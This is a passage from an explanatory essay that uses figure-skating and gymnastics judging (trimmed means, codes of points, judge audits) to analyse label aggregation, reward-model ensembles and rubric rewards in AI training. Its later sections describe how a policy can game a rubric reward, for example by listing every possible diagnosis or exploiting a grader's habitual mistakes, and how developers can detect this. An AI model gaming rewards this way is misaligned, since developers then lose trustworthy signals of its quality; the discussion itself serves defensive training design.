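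A coalition that wants to be sure of supplying five of nine judges needs five members on a fixed panel, but eight when three of twelve judges drop out at random. With six members, it would succeed half the time. But the draw doesn't reduce a coalition's average influence on the score, because six of twelve judges is the same share of the panel as an average of 4.5 of nine. It only makes that influence less predictable, and it does the same to the influence of honest judges.

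There are 220 ways to leave out three of twelve judges. In Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance*, the Yale statistician John Emerson says the computer's random choice among them could have greatly affected the rankings in the women's short programme at the 2006 European Championships. He also found that the silver and bronze medallists in pairs at that year's World Championships would have swapped places if all the judges' marks had counted.

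Zitzewitz describes the average of nine marks drawn at random from twelve as essentially the average of all twelve plus a random number. If one judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of all twelve has a standard deviation of 0.29 and the average of the nine has 0.33, so the ISU was using twelve judges to get the precision of nine. In 2010 it began shuffling the columns of its score sheets, which made it harder for outsiders to work out when the draw had changed a result.

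The random draw began in the same season as anonymous marking, so nobody can separate their effects on judges' behaviour. Together, the two changes didn't reduce the gain from having a compatriot on the panel. By the 2008–09 season, the ISU had cut panels at major championships back to nine judges to save money.

An AI developer who has paid for twelve labels should use all twelve and randomize earlier, when assigning annotators to items. Random assignment makes it hard for a group with a shared aim to concentrate on the items it cares about, and it wastes no labels.

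### Combining several labels for one item

Dropping the highest and lowest scores requires at least three judgments of the same thing, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair. With three labels, trimming leaves the median, which is about as precise as a plain mean of 2.2 labels if the errors are normal.

Collecting extra labels on each pair also reduces coverage. With a budget for 30,000 labels, a developer can collect one label on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. Because a reward model already averages over many similar responses, the first option often reduces noise just as well and covers more kinds of response. Repeated labels are better when a few annotators make very large errors, or when the developer needs to know how much people disagree.

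When annotators only choose between A and B, the median is the majority's choice. Training on the median changes what the reward model learns, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people disagree. If each of three annotators independently has a 60% chance of choosing A, the majority will choose A about 65% of the time, so the model will learn a stronger preference for A than it would from the individual choices.

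| Label used for training | A wins | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of nine | 73% | 1.01 |

The annotators' preference is equally mild in every row, but a majority vote of nine makes it look two and a half times as strong. In the idealised training described at the start, with β at 4, a policy that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving answers like A 84% of the time in the first row and 98% in the last. Training on every individual choice avoids this exaggeration.

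A majority vote can also erase the judgment of a minority who are right. In the earlier example of a fluent answer with an error that only 30% of annotators notice, a single annotator prefers the correct answer 30% of the time. A majority vote among three annotators selects it 22% of the time, and a vote among nine only 10%. Following the usual advice to collect more labels and take the majority makes the data worse in this case. Asking annotators to record the error they found would help more, because a colleague could then check it.

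Discarding the labels that disagree most can change the result more than trimming does. In the work on ratings and comparisons described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair. Suppose five annotators compare A with B on a scale from +3 (A is much better) to −3 (B is much better), and give +3, +3, +2, −1 and −2. The mean is +1.0 and the trimmed mean is +1.3, both modest leads for A. The three most similar labels are all positive and average +2.7. Keeping only those three removes both labels in favor of B and makes a divided panel look emphatic, whereas trimming removes one label from each end.

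### Trimming annotators instead of labels

Judge 1's marks in the free dance suggest that bias is easier to find in a judge's total than in individual marks. Almost none of the marks was extreme on its own, but together they amounted to a gap of nearly eight points. Likewise, an annotator who slightly favours long answers will seem normal on any single pair, and the habit will show only in the sum over hundreds of pairs.

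A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can therefore aggregate across annotators rather than across the labels for each pair, even if every pair has only one label. Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed a median method that does this to counter strategic annotators. It also limits the influence of a sincere annotator with an extreme preference for length.

Each annotator must label enough pairs for a reliable estimate of their bias, and the pairs must be comparable across annotators. If one person labels only legal questions, where good answers tend to be long, that person's apparent preference for long answers may be correct. An unusual annotator might also be the only specialist in the group. The estimates can help find people whose labels need a second look, but they don't justify excluding anyone automatically.

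### Combining reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. The policy is then like the competitor, and a flawed reward model is like a judge whom the competitor knows how to please.

Suppose five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy learns a trick, such as an odd closing phrase, that adds 10 points to one model's score. The trick raises the reward by 2 if the reward is the mean of the five scores, but by only about 0.3 if it is the trimmed mean or the median. Without such a trick, the plain mean is the better choice, for the same reason as in a panel of honest judges.

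Neither rule helps much if the reward models share their errors. In best-of-N selection among 100 equally good responses, a single model will pick the one it overrates most, by about 2.5 points on average. Averaging the scores of five models with independent errors reduces this to about 1.1. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all five, averaging reduces it only to 1.9, and even an unlimited number of such models would reduce it only to 1.8.

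Reward models trained on the same labels will probably have much in common, including any preference the annotators had for lists or confident wording. Using different starting models or random seeds changes only the errors that come from training. A developer who wants reward models that score lists differently needs labels from people who disagree about lists. Even then, the median of five models will follow any preference that at least three of them have learned.

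## Itemised scoring codes and rubrics

No rule for combining marks can remove a bias that most judges share. After their scandals, figure skating and gymnastics also changed what judges mark. Officials now score a routine piece by piece and add up the results. AI developers do something similar when they replace an overall rating with a rubric.

### The end of 6.0 and the perfect 10

From about 1900, each figure skating judge gave two marks between 0.0 and 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression. A judge who disliked a jump lowered the technical mark by whatever seemed right, and nobody could tell afterwards how much the judge had deducted for it. The ISU replaced this system with the code of points, at some events in the 2003–04 season and at all events a season later. Zitzewitz describes the code as an attempt to make scoring more objective and results harder to rig,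 and compares it to diving, where a dive's difficulty also has a value set in advance.

Gymnastics gave up the perfect 10 after the 2005 World Championships. The difficulty panel decides what the gymnast did, such as whether she connected two moves on the beam or reached a handstand on the bars. The execution panel deducts from 10 for faults in technique, form, artistry and composition. The final score is difficulty plus execution, minus any penalties. At the 2013 World Championships, according to *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, the average routine on the parallel bars scored 5.56 for difficulty and 8.02 for execution, or about 13.6 in total.

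### How one element becomes points

Mikhail Shaidorov of Kazakhstan had the highest score in the men's free skate at the 2026 Winter Olympics. Late in the programme he did a quadruple toe loop followed at once by a triple toe loop. The ISU's score sheet shows how the combination earned 17.92 points.

| Step | Who decides | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base value of the two jumps | The ISU's published table | 9.50 + 4.20 = 13.70 |
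| 10% bonus for a late jump | The rules | 13.70 × 1.1 = 15.07 |
| Grade of execution, with a trimmed mean of +3 | Nine judges | 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 |
| Total | | 17.92 |

The 0.95 is 10% of the harder jump's base value. Liu and Shen explain that a grade for a jump or step sequence is worth a fixed share of its base value, so the same grade is worth more on a harder jump.

The base value depends on a technical panel, usually of three officials. Skaters submit a list of planned elements, and the panel checks what they actually did and flags faults. A call by the panel can lower a skater's score twice, through the base value and through the judges' grades. For example, a triple Lutz late in the programme normally starts at 6.49 points, but Aleksandr Selevko of Estonia's started at 2.31 because the panel ruled that his jump was well short of three turns. All nine judges then gave the jump a grade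 of −5.

Finally, the judges mark composition, presentation and skating skills for the programme as a whole. Shaidorov averaged between 8.3 and 8.5 on each, which the scoring formula converted to 83.96 points. His elements earned 114.68, for a total of 198.64. Almost exactly half of the total came from judges' marks and the rest from the table of base values.

### Which marks the bias affects

The gain from having a compatriot on the panel came through the judges' marks, not through base values or deductions. Zitzewitz estimated the size of this gain for each part of the score.

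| Part of the score | Gain with a compatriot judge, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Deductions for falls and other obvious faults | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Grades of execution | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Programme components | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Having a compatriot in charge of the technical panel made no significant difference to any part of the score, perhaps because several officials share the panel's decisions. But the estimate for base value is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as the one in grades of execution.

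Zitzewitz also argues, on weaker evidence, that the bias grows as marks become more subjective. Among the five components that judges marked at the time, the gain ranged from 0.049 for skating skills to 0.069 for interpretation, with standard errors of about 0.012. Measured in standard deviations of skaters' scores, the gain was nearly the same for grades of execution (0.060) as for components (0.062).

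The differences between disciplines fit the argument better. In ice dancing, a compatriot judge raised the judged marks by 0.92 points, compared with 0.05 in men's skating. Ice dancing has fewer jumps, and its base values differ little between competitors. On the ISU's sheet for the 2026 Olympic free dance, the top three couples all had a base value of 46.79. Base values among the top 19 spanned 2.7 points, while total scores spanned 35. In the men's free skate, base values among the top twelve ranged from 73 to 100. Under the same code, the result can depend mostly on the table of base values or almost entirely on the judges, according to how much the competitors differ on the items in the table.

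Itemising scores did not visibly reduce the advantage of having a compatriot judge. Zitzewitz measured this advantage in standard deviations of total scores between skaters in the same round. It was 0.043 before the 2002 scandal, 0.052 when judges were anonymous but still used the 6.0 scale, and 0.051 under the code of points. Comparing the last two figures tests the code better, because judges were anonymous in both periods. Their standard errors are about 0.03 and 0.02, too large to rule out that the code halved the advantage. But under the code, about half of the variation in total scores came from base values and deductions, which judges did not control. This change should have reduced the advantage unless the bias in the remaining marks grew.

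Itemising also gives a judge more places to be slightly generous. If one judge had raised each of Shaidorov's twelve grades by one and each of his three component marks by 0.25, the smallest steps available, that judge's total would have risen by 10.8 points. That would have added 1.2 points to a plain average of nine judges. Second and third place in that free skate were only 0.17 points apart.

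### Are the separate marks independent?

An itemised rubric provides as many independent judgments as it has items only if the judge forms each mark separately. In Zitzewitz's data, different judges' marks for the same performance had a standard deviation of about 0.65 on each of the five components. If a judge's departures from the panel were unrelated across components, the total of the five marks would have a standard deviation of 0.65 × √5, or about 1.5. The actual figure was 2.6, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between a judge's departures on different components. At that correlation, five marks from one judge reduce noise only as much as 1.6 independent marks would.

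The skater's all-round ability can't explain this, because the comparison is between judges of the same performance. Leniency can explain some of it, since a generous judge will be generous on all five components. But leniency doesn't fit one case on the 2026 men's sheet. Judge 3 gave Stephen Gogolev of Canada 7.25, 7.50 and 7.50 for the three components, the lowest marks on the panel for each. The same judge gave Yuma Kagiyama of Japan 9.25 for all three, the highest on the panel for each. Whether the cause was taste or favouritism, the judge seems to have based all three marks on a single overall opinion of each skater.

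### How athletes adapted to the codes

The 10% bonus for late jumps is the clearest case of reward hacking. It was meant "to give credit for even distribution of difficulties in the program", according to a Canadian proposal quoted in the forum thread *2018-2019 Season*. But the bonus applied to every jump in the second half, so skaters could earn the largest bonus by leaving all their jumps until then.

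Alina Zagitova of Russia used that layout to win the 2018 Olympic title. According to Olympedia, an online record of the Games, she did all 11 of her free-skate jumps in the second half. She and her closest rival, Evgenia Medvedeva, also did all their short-programme jumps after halfway. In *Balancing act*, Hersh counted jumping passes, which can be single jumps or combinations. In the women's free skate, Zagitova did all seven passes in the bonus period, three others in the top ten did five, and the remaining six did four. Nine of the top ten men did five of their eight passes in the bonus period.

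Jumping on tired legs is harder, so Zagitova earned her extra points with skill. But the bonus was concentrating jumps instead of spreading them evenly. Judges could have marked down an unbalanced programme under composition, but she received 75.03 of a possible 80 points for components, according to the ISU's sheet. We can't rely on a subjective mark to correct a loophole elsewhere in the code.

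Canada proposed limiting the bonus to two jumping passes in the short programme and four in the free skate. In June 2018 the ISU set stricter limits of one and three. Some choreographers had already built programmes around Canada's proposal, and skaters had to pay to have them adjusted. The new rule worked, in that each of the top eleven men at the 2026 Olympics took exactly three bonuses in the free skate.

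Skaters still arrange their programmes around the bonus. In a free skate in autumn 2025, according to the ISU's sheet, the American Ilia Malinin saved his three most valuable combinations for the end, which earned him 4.87 bonus points. Three of his solo jumps in those places would have earned at most 3.3. Under the old rule, he could have earned 8.97 by doing all seven jumping passes late. The limit on the bonus cut the reward for exploiting the rule by nearly half and, as intended, restored some jumping to the first half.

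The number of points given for quadruple jumps was a second problem. Nathan Chen of the United States got 72.41 of his 115.11 base points in the 2018 Olympic free skate from six quads. Fabio Bianchetti, who chaired the ISU's technical committee for singles and pairs, told Hersh that a quad with a fall used to earn more than a good triple. A skater who was sure to fall on a quad could therefore still score more by trying it than by landing a good triple.

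The ISU cut the base values of three of the five types of quad by more than 10% and the other two by nearly 8%. It widened the grades from ±3 to ±5, with −5 as the guideline for a fall, and let skaters repeat only one type of quad instead of two. Under the values on the 2026 sheets, a quad Lutz with a fall earns 11.50 − 5.75 − 1 = 4.75 points. A triple Lutz with a grade of +2 earns 7.08. If the skater lands the quad with the same grade, it earns 13.80. The gamble now pays when

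4.75 + p × (13.80 − 4.75) > 7.08

where p is the chance of landing the quad, assuming that the triple is certain and every failed quad ends in a fall. The break-even chance is about 26%. Under the prices Bianchetti described, it was zero.

By one fan's calculation, the repair meant that a fallen quad Salchow would earn 4.85 before the one-point deduction, almost as much as the 4.95 for a perfect double Axel. Alexander Lakernik, an ISU vice-president, replied that judges should first decide what grade the jump would have earned without the fall and then subtract five grades, so a very good jump with a late fall would get −3 or −4. In practice, judges don't seem to make this distinction. Among the top 18 men in the 2026 free skate, seven fell on a quad, and 62 of the 63 grades they received for those jumps were −5.

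In gymnastics, a tenth of a point for difficulty offsets a tenth lost in execution, so a harder move raises the expected score whenever it adds more for difficulty than it loses in expected deductions. On the women's uneven bars in 2013, a routine one standard deviation harder was worth 0.89 points more, enough to offset execution almost a full standard deviation worse. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* mentions a claim that at least one country deliberately accepts lower execution scores in return for difficulty, but doesn't name the country or test the claim. This strategy exploits the scoring code only if the federation awards too many points for difficulty.

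### How a rubric becomes a reward

*IRIS* (2023), a project on scoring skating by computer, describes the judges' score sheet as a rubric in which the scores for separate criteria are added together. A rubric reward for a language model works in much the same way.

First, an expert or another language model writes criteria for a prompt, or for a type of prompt, and gives each a weight. Faults can have negative weights, like deductions in skating. The policy then writes a response, and a grader, usually a language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. A formula combines the decisions:

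reward = sum of (weight × criterion score) / sum of the positive weights

Each criterion is scored 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't, although some rubrics allow values in between. Training then proceeds as with an ordinary reward model.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
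| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks which tablets the user takes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Tells the user to stop taking the tablets | −6 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

A grader giving a single overall rating might prefer B because it is more thorough. With the rubric, the grader has to check for the dangerous advice, and the developer can see why B lost. This could help with the fluent but wrong answers described earlier, where only 30% of annotators noticed the error. If a criterion naming the error raised that figure to 80%, a majority of three annotators would choose the correct answer about 90% of the time instead of 22%. But a rubric helps this way only with errors its author foresaw, while a grader giving an overall rating can mark an answer down for a fault nobody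 listed.

A developer can test whether a rubric works better than overall ratings for a particular task by training two copies of the same policy, one on each kind of score, with the same prompts and grading model. Experts who haven't seen the rubric should then compare the responses without knowing which policy wrote them. Scoring both policies with the rubric would favour the one trained on it, just as counting bonus points would have made Zagitova's jump layout look like an improvement in skating.

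### What the rubric leaves to judgment

Some criteria, such as "gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C", are like base values because a grader can check them against the text. Others, such as "explains the mechanism clearly", are closer to component marks. The skating results suggest that moving points to checkable criteria protects only those points from bias, and that graders can still favour confident or well-formatted answers on the other criteria.

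Ice dancing shows how the subjective part of a score can come to decide the ranking. Suppose a rubric has eight factual criteria and two about style, all weighted equally, so style is nominally worth 20% of the reward. Once the policy meets all eight factual criteria every time, style accounts for all the differences in reward between its responses. Further training can then raise the reward only through style, even though the weights are unchanged.

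A criterion's real influence depends on how much responses differ on it. In the 2026 men's free skate, components supplied 47% of the top twelve skaters' points, but their standard deviation across skaters was only 2.6 points, compared with 7.9 for base value and 6.5 for grades of execution. Gymnastics adds difficulty and execution scores on every apparatus, but which of the two varies more depends on the apparatus. In 2013, difficulty varied more than execution on the men's high bar (1.07 against 0.69), while execution varied more on the women's beam (0.98 against 0.65). A developer should calculate each criterion's spread on the policy's own responses and recalculate it as training proceeds.

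Someone also has to decide the weights, and a mistake in them affects every response in the same direction. More graders won't help, because they all apply the same weights. Experts revise the ISU's table of point values, and skaters, coaches and fans argue about it in public. A rubric that one expert or one model wrote for a single prompt may have had no such scrutiny. Having several experts set weights independently would at least show where they disagree.

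A weighted sum also lets good style make up for a serious error. One alternative is a gate, a criterion that sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails it. Bianchetti said some people wanted a similar rule for falls, with no points for the jump, but preferred to give skaters some credit for the risk. A gate suits errors that make an answer useless or dangerous. It works less well for a hard task that the policy rarely completes, because nearly every attempt then gets zero, and a near miss earns the same reward as a hopeless attempt.

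The grader may also form one overall impression of the response and let it influence every criterion. If errors on ten criteria were as correlated as skating judges' component marks, the ten would reduce noise only as much as 1.7 independent criteria. A developer can test for this influence by adding spelling mistakes to a response and checking whether its scores for factual accuracy fall. Grading each criterion in a separate request stops earlier verdicts from influencing later ones, but the grader still sees the whole response each time.

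### How a policy can exploit a rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric it has never seen, because it learns from the rewards which responses score well. The simplest exploit is to include everything. If a criterion gives credit for mentioning the correct diagnosis, a response that lists twenty possible diagnoses will probably earn it. The developer can add a penalty for irrelevant diagnoses, but a careful answer that discusses three real possibilities might then lose points too. Developers overcorrected in the same way when they tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers.

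The policy can also exploit the grader's mistakes. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the grader wrongly credits a worthless response on each one 10% of the time, independently. Such responses score 1 out of 10 on average, but the best of 64 scores about 3.7. If the mistakes have a pattern, training can do more damage than picking the best of many responses, because a policy that finds, for example, a phrase the grader accepts as proof of a calculation can use it in every answer.

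Splitting an overall rating into criteria makes the grader's errors easier to find, though it doesn't remove them. The developer can see which criterion's pass rate is rising and ask a person to check a sample of those passes, whereas a rise in the overall rating wouldn't show where to look.

### The speed of exploitation and repair

Sports revise their codes slowly. The ISU reviews base values once a year, and the congress that limited the bonus meets every two years. The ISU is still revising the code more than twenty years after introducing it. Slater's *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating* describes a new choreographic spin with its own base value and small changes to jump values. Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* reports stricter guidance on grades of execution.

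This pace is tolerable because athletes also adapt slowly. A skater can move jumps to the second half of a program within a season, but learning a new quad takes far longer. Zitzewitz's sample for the code of points has 15,159 performances from six seasons of major, Grand Prix and junior events. If a developer samples 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a single training step produces 16,000 scored responses, more than that entire sample. A policy could therefore find an exploit and use it across many responses in an afternoon, long before anyone meets to revise the rubric.

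Developers can also act faster than federations. They can stop a run, correct the rubric, rescore every stored response, and restart from a version of the policy from before the exploit. The ISU couldn't ask skaters to forget a layout, and it had to consider families who had paid for choreography. But developers must first notice the exploit, and they can't detect it from the rubric score, because the exploit raises that score.

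Checking whether a policy is exploiting a rubric requires evidence from outside the rubric. At regular intervals during training, the developer can ask experts to compare new responses with earlier ones without seeing the criteria or the scores. If the rubric score keeps rising while the experts' preference for the new responses levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the rubric. With 400 comparisons, the new responses' win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large decline but not a slow one. The experts may share the rubric author's tastes, so at least some of them should come from a different group than the author.

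## Selecting, naming and auditing judges

Trimming and itemised codes limit what a biased judge can do once on the panel. A federation can also appoint less biased judges beforehand, or publish who gave each mark and check every judge's record afterwards.

### Who chooses the judges

In ski jumping, the international federation picks the judges for competitions such as the Olympics. In figure skating, event organisers traditionally chose only which countries would supply judges, and each country's federation chose the person. Zitzewitz compared the past marks of judges who were and weren't selected. Ski jumping's federation chose the least biased judges, while the national skating federations chose the most biased.

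The way judges are selected also affects those who hope to be chosen. Ski jumping judges favoured compatriots less at lower-level competitions, apparently because they didn't want to lose the chance to judge the Olympics. Skating judges, by contrast, were more biased at lesser events, and Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may make them more biased than they would like to be.

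Zitzewitz found that the bias a country's skating judges had shown before the 2002 scandal predicted how much its skaters gained from a compatriot judge between 2003 and 2009. The fitted gain in execution and component marks ranged from about zero for the least biased country to 0.84 points for the most biased. After the scandal, the ISU discussed choosing the judges itself, but the federations kept that power.

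Gymnastics shows that central appointment doesn't guarantee better judges. In artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, the FIG added two hand-picked reference judges to the usual panel of five. If the two agreed but differed enough from the panel, the final score was the average of the reference score and the panel's trimmed mean. Each reference judge's mark then made up one quarter of the final score, and each of the three panel marks left after trimming made up one sixth.

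Heiniger and Mercier found that the reference judges in artistic gymnastics were not significantly more accurate than the ordinary ones (p = 0.18). In the other disciplines, they were either statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary judges or less accurate. Heiniger and Mercier advised the FIG to keep the reference judges, because a larger panel is more robust, but to stop giving them extra power. This doesn't contradict the ski jumping result, because the gymnastics comparison measured overall accuracy, not favouritism. But a federation that wants better judges has to choose them based on their records, whoever makes the choice.

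Conflict-of-interest rules exclude people for their position rather than their record. Hersh's *International figure skating officials finally get the message* describes rules the ISU adopted in 2019 that bar presidents and other senior officers of national federations from serving as referees or on technical panels at certain events. At the Olympics, nobody can take those jobs if their country had a top-five skater in that discipline at the previous world championships or can reasonably expect one at the Games.

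The rules are stricter for these officials than for the judges who give the marks. Yet Zitzewitz found that a compatriot judge raised a skater's scores, while a compatriot referee or head of the technical panel brought no significant gain. The ISU may still have had good reasons to start with the technical panel, since one of its calls can lower a skater's score by several points.

### Fourteen years of anonymous marks

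From the 2002–03 season, the ISU stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark. It argued, much as supporters of secret ballots do, that a federation that pressured a judge could no longer check how the judge had voted, and that a judge who had agreed to trade votes could secretly break the deal. Opponents replied that anonymity would also hide favouritism. The American federation opposed the change for that reason and kept named marks at its own national competitions.

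The ISU went further than the argument required. It removed the link between judges and marks from the published results of some earlier competitions, and at major championships it listed judges as representing the ISU instead of their countries. Zitzewitz, who had collected the older marks before the link was removed, points out that such steps make it harder for outsiders to detect a deal but are unlikely to stop insiders from enforcing one.

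When judges' marks are anonymous, researchers can't compare a French judge's marks with the other judges', but they can still measure the compatriot-judge effect, the total gain from having a compatriot on the panel. Zitzewitz measured it in three samples with the regression described earlier.

| Sample | Events | Performances | Judges named? | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | 16 | 2,976 | Yes | 6.0 scale |
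| 2002–04 | 23 | 3,678 | No | 6.0 scale |
| 2003–09 | 107 | 15,159 | No | Code of points |

The first two are the best test because the scale stayed the same. The effect rose about 20%, from 0.053 points to 0.064. Panels also grew, from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced the effect by about 6% if judges had behaved as before.

But the standard errors were 0.043 and 0.035, so the size of the change is very uncertain. If we treat the two samples as independent, the estimates are consistent with anything from the effect disappearing to it more than tripling. The advantage of competing at home also rose, from roughly zero to 0.124 points, though that change could also be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that anonymity brought no obvious benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

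Zitzewitz objected more generally to leaving the monitoring of judges to the ISU, which had promised to do it thoroughly when it introduced anonymity. He argued that an organisation with a monopoly on monitoring is more open to influence from interested parties, whereas anyone can analyse published marks, and analysts can correct one another. He recommended restoring the judges' names and releasing the marks as a ready-made dataset, because extracting them from web pages and PDF files had taken him a long time.

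Complaints about the judging at the 2014 Olympics reopened the question of judges' anonymity. At the ISU's congress in Dublin that June, the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending it. The proposal won a majority of the votes but failed, according to Around the Rings' *ISU Upholds Election Changes* (2021). *South Korea embraces anonymous judging at ISU Congress* (Smith, 2014) reports that South Korea voted to keep anonymity, although a petition against the result of the women's event in Sochi had drawn two million signatures. The ISU restored named marks in 2016.

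Attaching judges' names to their marks hasn't ended favouritism. Liu and Shen found it throughout the following decade, and most judges who marked competitors from their own country at the 2026 Olympics favoured them. But officials and outsiders can now trace each mark to a particular judge. Heiniger and Mercier mention two Chinese judges who were suspended for favouritism at the 2018 Olympics.

### Does being watched change behaviour?

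Ski jumping offers another test, because the pandemic removed spectators from some competitions. Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner found that judges favoured jumpers from their own country and jumpers who had a compatriot among the other judges, and that this favouritism was lower when a crowd was present. The data covered 126 competitions over five years (LMU, *Lack of transparency influences ski jumping competition*, 2022).

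The pandemic also changed how people travelled and trained, so the crowd may not explain the whole difference. If it does, the result is interesting because spectators can boo a judge but can't punish one as a federation can.

Publicity may have had a similar effect in American basketball. Heiniger and Mercier cite research showing that referees were biased against players of a different race, and that this bias disappeared after the first study of it received wide attention. The referees may not have known they were biased, so publicity could help even where nobody is cheating. In skating, national favouritism has persisted despite being public knowledge for decades. Skating judges may have more to lose by disappointing a federation than by being named in a statistical study of bias.

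### Measuring a judge's errors fairly

A federation can audit its judges if each mark is recorded with the judge's name, but it first has to decide how large an error is acceptable. A fixed limit is unfair because some performances are harder to mark. Heiniger and Mercier compare a judge who gives 5.3 to a parallel bars routine worth 5.0 with one who gives 9.9 to a vault worth 9.6, and ask how much more leniently the FIG should treat the first. Both judges are wrong by 0.3, but the parallel bars routine has more faults to count, and judges normally disagree about it more.

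Suppose the FIG called any error above 0.2 unacceptable. The next table shows how often an average judge in men's artistic gymnastics would exceed that limit, assuming errors are normally distributed.

| True score | Typical error | Marks wrong by more than 0.2 | Limit of twice the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 | 52% | 0.62 |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 3% | 0.18 |

Under the fixed limit, a judge in a qualifying round with many weak gymnasts would fail half the time, while an equally good judge in a final would almost never fail. An error of 0.19 in the final would also pass, even though it is twice the normal size and could decide a medal.

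Heiniger and Mercier's method adjusts the limit to the performance. It starts with an estimate of the true score, c, usually the median of all available marks, and calculates each judge's distance from it. Across thousands of routines, it then estimates how widely judges' marks spread at each level of c. In gymnastics an exponential curve fits that spread well:

typical error at c = α + β × exp(γ × c), but never less than 0.05

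The three constants α, β and γ come from the data, separately for each apparatus. The floor of 0.05 stops the curve from falling to zero or below for near-perfect routines. Every error is then divided by the typical error at that level, and the judge's overall marking score is

M = √(average of (error / typical error)²)

A perfect judge would have an M of 0, and a judge whose error always equalled the typical error would have an M of 1. Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. For example, a judge who is wrong by half the typical error on nine routines and by three times the typical error on a tenth gets an M of 1.06, slightly worse than a judge who always makes the typical error.

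When Heiniger and Mercier used one curve for all of artistic gymnastics instead of one per apparatus, pommel horse judges looked worse than vault judges. The FIG thought it highly unlikely that they really were less competent, and the difference largely disappeared with separate curves. The FIG can also use M to assess its accreditation exams. The execution exam in men's gymnastics has 30 routines, five per apparatus. If errors are normally distributed, M has a standard error of about 13% with 30 marks and about 32% with five, which is too imprecise to separate good judges from average ones. A thousand marks from real competitions reduce the standard error to about 2%.

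Using large samples, Heiniger and Mercier found that female judges' marks were about 15% more accurate than male judges' in artistic gymnastics. Men judge six apparatus and women four, so differences in training could explain the gap. But there was still a smaller gap in trampoline, where men and women have the same training and sit on the same panels. Heiniger and Mercier suspect that the gap arises because more women take up gymnastics. Nearly all judges are former gymnasts, and a larger pool should contain more people who are very good at judging.

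They also tested whether to audit judges by how well they ranked the gymnasts. They simulated 1,000 average judges marking the men's floor final at the 2016 Olympics and scored the resulting rankings with several measures. Some measures gave almost the same information as M. Others gave poor scores to good judges who made a small error between two medallists, and good scores to erratic judges who got the podium right by luck. The FIG stopped using rankings in its audits.

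### What counts as the right score

An audit can only be as accurate as the score it treats as true. The panel's median score can be wrong on a single routine, but over hundreds of routines the errors average out, provided they are not all in the same direction.

Officials can replace the median with a score from a video review, which has the weaknesses described earlier. During a competition, they can use a second panel of observers. Heiniger and Mercier found that these observers were on average no more accurate than the regular judges, and sometimes less so. They recommend pooling all the marks when the two groups disagree, instead of letting the observers overrule the panel.

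Because the method compares judges with one another, half of them will always be worse than the median judge, even if all of them are excellent. Gymnasts improve and the code changes every four years, so Heiniger and Mercier recommend re-estimating the curves for each Olympic cycle.

### Judge rankings and computer assistance

Figure skating is moving towards appointing judges based on their past marking. *ISU Congress 2026* (Slater, 2026) reports that the ISU announced in June 2026 that it had analysed three seasons of marks with the company Maelstrom, covering 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. The system rates judges on accuracy, consistency and fairness. The ISU will use the rankings to appoint judges for the World Championships from the 2026–27 season, and plans to extend them to other major events.

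Some details come only from a viewer's notes in cocteautwin's forum thread *ISU Congress 2026*. According to these notes, 15 to 20 of 51 judges at the 2026 Olympics showed significant bias towards their own country. If none of them were biased, we would expect two or three to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Also according to the notes, the ISU will add expert reviews because a judge who disagrees with the panel is sometimes right. Without such reviews, ranking judges by how closely they match the panel would give them another reason to avoid unusual marks.

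The ISU has also created the post of Head of Officials, which is responsible for training, evaluating and appointing officials. Emilie Billow is the first to hold it in figure skating. Kellar (2026), in *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency*, reports that Billow has described plans for educating judges, holding them accountable and using technology. One office can now use a judge's record to decide the next appointment, as happens in ski jumping. But Zitzewitz's objection to a monopoly on monitoring applies here too, unless outsiders can check the rankings against the marks.

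Computers already assist gymnastics judges. A system developed by the FIG and Fujitsu uses cameras to build a three-dimensional model of the gymnast's body, and by the 2023 World Championships it covered all ten apparatus. It can measure the angle of a handstand without being influenced by the gymnast's reputation. Its accuracy matters most near the code's thresholds for deductions. If the code deducts a tenth for a handstand more than 15 degrees from vertical, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the system will wrongly penalise a handstand at 14 degrees about 31% of the time.

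Slater says the ISU is exploring technology with Swiss Timing and another company, Aiving, that could support skating officials. A camera could help decide whether a jump was fully rotated. But skaters with a compatriot on the panel gained through execution grades and component marks, and judges would still decide most of those even if a camera measured rotation.

### Auditing annotators

An AI developer can audit annotators only if every label has a stable identifier, not necessarily a name, for the person who gave it. The secrecy that skating tried works better in labelling, because developers can hide annotators' identities from one another and from the public while still tracking which annotator gave each label. Annotators then can't copy a respected colleague, but the developer can still find an annotator who always chooses the longer answer.

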